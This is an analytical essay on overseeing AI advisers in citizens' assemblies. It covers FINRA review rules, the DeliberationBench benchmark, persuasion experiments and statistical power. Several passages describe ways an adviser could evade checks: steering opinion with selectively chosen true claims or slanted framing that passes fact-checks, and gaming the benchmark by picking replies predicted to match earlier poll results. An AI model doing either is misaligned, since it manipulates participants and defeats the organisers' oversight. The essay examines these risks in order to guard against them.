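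FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (9 July 2026) acknowledges that the speed and volume of AI-generated messages make prior approval harder to apply, and proposes to end the general requirement for it. Each firm would decide in written procedures which kinds of retail communication need approval before use, based on factors such as the product's complexity, whether the message recommends an investment and whether it appears tailored to an individual. The proposal would also drop the distinction between static and interactive content, which FINRA says has blurred. A firm that didn't review everything in advance would have to train its staff, monitor what they sent and keep evidence that it had done so. It would remain fully responsible for every message, whether a person or a program wrote it.

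The notice also contains figures on how well prior approval has worked. Between 2023 and 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had to file after first use and found 10 percent noncompliant. Of the 4,501 that firms had to file before use, 24 percent were noncompliant. A principal at the firm should already have approved every communication in both groups. Some of the violations were technical, and a principal is a colleague of the people who wrote the text, so the figures don't show how an advisory committee of opponents would perform. But they suggest that one insider's approval doesn't prove a text is sound.

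The higher noncompliance rate for material filed before use comes mostly from newcomers. Firms in their first year submitted 1,295 of those filings, of which 69 percent were noncompliant, compared with about 6 percent of the rest. Nearly every organiser of a mini-public with an AI adviser is also a newcomer. FINRA's staff also needed an average of 15 business days in 2025 to review a communication filed after use, and many mini-publics would be over by then.

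Comments on the proposal were due by 11 September. Mannello, in *Sean Mannello Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, supported it, arguing that the present rule often demands the same review for messages with very different risks. However, Corso (2026), in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*, reports that a coalition of state regulators urged FINRA to watch brokers' use of AI and social media more closely. On 15 October the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that approves FINRA's rules, accepted a change to the same rule. The change concerned forecasts of investment returns, according to National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns*, and did not settle the question of prior approval.

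The brokerage rules are therefore a precedent for reviewing conversations after the fact, and may become one for dropping compulsory approval more widely. But FINRA does not rely on sampling alone. Its 2026 oversight report, quoted in *AI In The Crosshairs* (Young, 2026), recommends "robust testing" of generative AI and continuing checks on prompts and responses. Firms have strong reasons to take these recommendations seriously because of the rules behind them.

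A mini-public usually has no equivalent of those rules. Its organisers may delete the conversations when the event ends, whereas a broker must keep its own. A brokerage firm has a qualified principal responsible for supervision, but in a mini-public that responsibility may be spread among the organisers, the advisory committee and the company that supplies the model. Organisers could fix both problems fairly easily by promising in advance to keep the logs and by making one named person responsible for the review.

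Legal liability is much harder to copy. A broker who misleads customers risks a fine or a suspension, and an outside regulator can inspect the firm's records. No regulator inspects a citizens' assembly for slant. An investor who loses money after bad advice can point to the loss and complain about the firm. Maria, who heard only one side of the street plan, would have no such loss and would probably not know anything had gone wrong.

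## Can the adviser be judged by how it moves opinions?

Maria did not notice that she had heard only one side, but her questionnaires might show it. A Deliberative Poll already asks for participants' opinions before and after the event, so organisers can see how opinions moved without reading the conversations. If people who used an AI adviser changed their minds much as people do in a process that both sides accept, that would be some evidence that the adviser was fair.

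An advisory committee judges a text without measuring its effect on readers. A test of opinion change measures only that effect, so it works however many answers the adviser writes, even if no two participants get the same one.

### Past Deliberative Polls as a yardstick

Organisers can't require that opinions stay the same. People who learn how little the United States spends on foreign aid may reasonably want to spend more, as they did in the 2003 poll, and an adviser that never changed anyone's mind would probably have taught people very little. But tenants and landlords won't agree on which changes are improvements.

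In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose past Deliberative Polls as the standard, because people can agree that a process was fair without agreeing on what the outcome should be. They argue that talking to people who disagree doesn't clearly favour any party, that participants hear facts and arguments they would otherwise have missed, and that they change their minds mainly because of reasons they accept. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run more than 150 of these polls, and participants' average opinion often changes substantially.

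But the standard depends on the quality of the polls. Hewitt and colleagues concede that somebody still has to choose the information in the briefing materials. If a committee overlooked a slant in those materials in 2021, the resulting opinion change would now count as the correct one for a chatbot to produce. More than half of the proposals Hewitt and colleagues used come from Meta's 2023 forum, for which Meta reportedly named neither the committee members nor the experts.

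### What DeliberationBench measured

The benchmark combines 65 proposals on 12 topics from four polls.

| Deliberative Poll | American participants | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | 523 | Taxes and benefits |
| America in One Room, 2021 | 962 | Climate and energy |
| America in One Room, 2022 | 582 | Voting rules and ranked-choice voting |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 393 | AI chatbots |

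Hewitt and colleagues then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each of them one topic and one of six models. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout. Participants rated the proposals on their topic from 0 to 10, talked to the model, and rated the proposals again. The model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. On average, conversations lasted ten minutes and participants sent 6.6 messages.

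A quarter of the participants talked to the model about travel instead. This control group was needed because half the topics were about chatbots, and talking to a chatbot for ten minutes might change someone's opinion of chatbots whatever they talked about. People may also give a different rating the second time just because they have thought about the question longer.

About 44 percent of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction.

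For each proposal, the researchers compared the change in the average rating with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, with a p-value of 0.02 for the political proposals and 0.01 for those on chatbots. If there were no real association, chance would produce one this strong only 2 percent or 1 percent of the time, but these p-values do not measure how closely the changes matched. The travel group showed no evidence of an association (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so discussing the topic seems to have made the difference. The association also held within each party and among people who began with similar opinions.

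Other results looked less like deliberation. In the polls, the spread of opinions (the standard deviation of the ratings) shrank by 0.13. After the AI conversations, it grew by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. This growth was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the travel group (p = 0.07), so the discussions may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican fell by 0.31 points in the polls. With AI it rose by 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

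Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may have caused the wider spread, but they did not test this. A simpler difference between the two settings is that a Republican at a Deliberative Poll spends hours in a room with Democrats who explain why they disagree, and nobody in the online experiment did. An adviser in a mini-public would be only one part of the event, so the group discussions might still bring people's opinions closer together.

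### What a good average can hide

An association across 65 proposals shows that the overall pattern is similar. It doesn't show that the adviser moved opinion the right way on any particular proposal, and an assembly may have only a few proposals to consider. Suppose an earlier poll and an AI adviser produced these average changes on five proposals about rent control:

| Proposal | Change in the poll | Change with the adviser |
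|---|---|---|
| Cap annual rent rises | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Exempt new buildings | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Let landlords pass on repair costs | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Freeze all rents for five years | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Abolish all existing limits | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.81, which most people would call strong (1 is a perfect match). But on repair costs, the adviser moved people in the opposite direction from the poll, so the landlords would have good reason to object.

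The average rating for a single proposal can also stay the same while people's opinions move further apart. If Maria's rating of the street trees falls from 4 to 2 and David's rises from 6 to 8, their average is 5 both times, but the gap between them triples. A committee should therefore look at the changes among supporters and opponents separately, and at the spread of ratings, before it is reassured by an average.

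### How far a conversation can move people

Experiments in which models try to persuade people give some idea of how much influence a badly slanted adviser could have. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The average set-up raised agreement by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points when they combined the model, instructions and training that worked best, and 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start.

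In the same experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the model. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5. A briefing document is longer than 200 words and isn't written to persuade, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. But they suggest that a slanted adviser would do more harm than an equally slanted document.

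Adapting the argument to the individual increased the effect by less than half a point on average. Instructions to supply facts and evidence increased it much more, from 8.3 points with a plain instruction to be persuasive to 10.6. Across persuasion strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more agreement.

A mini-public relies on rival experts to correct each other, so it also matters how models compare with skilled human advocates. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and paid them to research their issues for about eight hours. The debaters and several AI models argued for the same British policies in separate text conversations. The models moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points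 further than professional canvassers did.

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its replies to about the debaters' length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it.

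Organisers could therefore probably reduce an adviser's influence by keeping its answers short, like BallotBot's 96-word answers. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered. Short answers also have a drawback, because people who talked to the restricted AI felt they had learned less.

When the researchers asked people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline does little to help an assembly whose members use the adviser on Saturday and vote on Sunday.

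Outside experiments, campaigners must first get people to talk to a chatbot. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimated that a chatbot would cost 48 to 74 dollars per persuaded voter, compared with 100 dollars for ordinary campaigning, but concluded that campaigns would find the chatbot much harder to use on a large scale. A mini-public removes the obstacle of getting people to talk to the chatbot, because its members have set aside the time and have a reason to ask questions, and the organisers recommend the adviser.

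### Accurate answers that still move votes

The evidence suggests that persuasion does not depend on falsehoods, so fact-checking an AI adviser may not remove most of the danger. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use invented information. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive than when it had ordinary instructions to use facts. The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. GPT-4o's claims, for example, were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was instructed to supply information and 78 percent otherwise. But the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, and there was no sign that they made the models more persuasive.

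The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more inaccurate claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. So participants cannot replace a fact-checker, and even a perfect fact-checker would leave an adviser with plenty of true claims to persuade people with.

A rent control adviser could make 15 true claims for the landlords and 5 for the tenants in one conversation, and a fact-checker would approve all 20. If opposing claims cancel out and each remaining claim moves opinion by about 0.3 points, the ten extra claims would move the user about 3 points out of 100 toward the landlords' side. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 figure describes a pattern across conversations and may not be the effect of adding a claim. But a shift of that size in every user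 could decide a close vote.

Opinions can depend on how facts are framed as well as how many are given. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, gave three chatbots the same accurate information about American defence spending. The first presented it neutrally, the second framed it to favour cuts, for example by citing the needs of schools and health care, and the third framed it to favour an increase. People who talked to the second chatbot ended up wanting lower spending than the neutral group, and those who talked to the third wanted higher spending.

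Some participants moved the other way. A third of conservatives resisted the chatbot that favoured cuts, and more than half of liberals resisted the one that favoured an increase, often by taking a stronger version of their original position. In an assembly, such reactions would partly cancel out in the average and widen the spread of opinions. But the study was small and exploratory. Of 514 people recruited, 178 dropped out or did not complete the required steps, which makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

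The adviser can persuade without being told to. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, studied the summaries that chatbots write in reply to simple questions about historical events. According to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), even summaries not designed to change minds shifted readers' social and political opinions. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that, in spoken conversations, a model with no instructions to take a side moved opinions in the same direction as one told to argue that matters had not gone far enough, and about two-fifths as much.

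One piece of evidence supports fact-checking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people and language models tried to persuade others to choose an answer, which was sometimes the wrong one. Only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained true but misleading statements and no false ones, so a fact-checker could have flagged nearly all the other conversations that misled people. But those questions had correct answers. Someone who wants to tilt a discussion of rent control can use true arguments on either side, and has less need to lie. The judges in that study also agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

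### Would a match with the polls mean good influence?

The best argument for measuring opinions is that it would detect a persuasive imbalance that had passed a fact-check. But it can't show why opinions moved. Suppose support for rent control fell by half a point in an earlier poll, after participants heard economists disagree about its effect on building. An adviser could cause the same drop by inventing a city where rent control had emptied a thousand flats, and measuring opinions would not distinguish the two cases.

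Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot may change opinions by a different route from deliberation even if the result is similar. They also accept that a chatbot might sometimes do better than the poll by supplying a relevant fact that the briefing lacked, and that it shouldn't be penalised for this. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time and being especially suspicious of any that benefit the company that made the model. If, for instance, a company's own chatbot raised support for the secret use of past conversations when the poll had lowered it, somebody ought to read its conversations to find out what it had told people, even though this approach was supposed to make reading them unnecessary.

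They also warn developers not to use the benchmark as a training target. The 2025 experiments show what could go wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change a user's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one predicted to persuade most. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

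A developer who wanted a high score on DeliberationBench could use the same method, but choose the reply whose predicted change is closest to the poll's result. The benchmark's data are public, so that result would be easy to obtain. The chatbot would then use whatever replies worked to steer people towards the answers that earlier participants had reached by thinking, and its high score would be evidence only of its training.

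Polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and many other questions because the relevant facts had changed within a few years of the last poll, and they expect that many of the 65 proposals will soon need new data. The participants in Meta's 2023 forum were discussing chatbots less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. People who deliberated on the same proposals today might well change their minds in a different direction, and an adviser that gave them current information would then look biased when judged against the old result.

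Most mini-publics have no earlier Deliberative Poll to use. Nobody has held one on the trees in Maria's street, and a national poll on cars in cities would not help much, because the arguments about her street depend on 60 parking spaces and a two-year building site. Results from another country might not transfer either, and Hewitt and colleagues' data are entirely American. The benchmark is therefore more useful for monitoring general chatbots on national issues than for approving the adviser to a particular assembly.

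### How small an effect can an assembly detect?

Organisers could do without an earlier poll by running an experiment during the event. Everyone would get the vetted briefing document, and a randomly chosen half of the participants would also get the adviser. Without this comparison, organisers couldn't separate the adviser's effect from that of the experts and the group discussions.

Suppose the assembly has 150 members, 75 in each half, and everyone finally rates rent control from 0 to 10. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

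2.5 × √(1/75 + 1/75) = 0.41

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the false alarms plus 0.84 for the 80 percent). That is 2.8 × 0.41, or about 1.1 points. Smaller differences need far more people, because halving the difference quadruples the number:

| Difference to be detected | Participants needed in total |
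|---|---|
| 1.1 points | about 150 |
| 1.0 point | 196 |
| 0.5 points | 784 |
| 0.2 points | 4,900 |

In the 2025 experiments, models trying to persuade people moved them by an average of 9.4 points out of 100, which is 0.94 on this scale. An assembly of 150 would have only about a 63 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. So the organisers could give participants an adviser secretly instructed to argue for the landlords, run a properly randomised experiment on it, and still have more than a one-in-three chance of finding no significant effect. An accidental slant would probably be smaller and harder to detect. BallotBot's experiment had almost ten times as many people and was still inconclusive about whether the chatbot had changed their votes.

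The organisers can detect smaller differences by adjusting for participants' first ratings. If the first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.8, this reduces the relevant standard deviation to 2.5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 1.5, and the smallest reliably detectable difference to about 0.7 points.

Discussion, by contrast, can make the adviser's effect look smaller than it is. If Maria has the adviser and David does not, she may repeat its arguments in their small group and so influence him too. This brings the opinions of the half with the adviser and the half without it closer together. Organisers can prevent this by giving the adviser to whole groups, but members of a group tend to end up with similar opinions, which reduces the effective sample size. With groups of about ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' ratings, the smallest detectable difference rises from 1.1 points to about 1.6.

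Asking about more proposals is of limited help because it also produces more false alarms. With 38 proposals, as at Meta's forum, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm on each, organisers should expect about two significant differences even if the adviser has no effect. They could name the two or three most important proposals in advance and test only those.

Small groups also weaken one of DeliberationBench's more reassuring results. Hewitt and colleagues found no robust differences between the six models in how they changed people's opinions. With 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the comparison could easily have missed moderate differences. Organisers should not conclude from this result that the choice of model doesn't matter.

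An assembly can't recruit another 600 members to test its adviser, but it could pay 784 outsiders to join an online trial before the event. Half would read the vetted briefing document, half would question the adviser, and everyone would rate the proposals before and afterwards. The trial wouldn't need an old poll because it would compare the adviser with a document that both sides have already corrected. If the adviser's users ended up half a point closer to the landlords' position than the document's readers did, the trial would probably detect the difference. The committee would then have to read some of the conversations to learn whether the adviser had slanted its answers or had answered a good question that the document left out.
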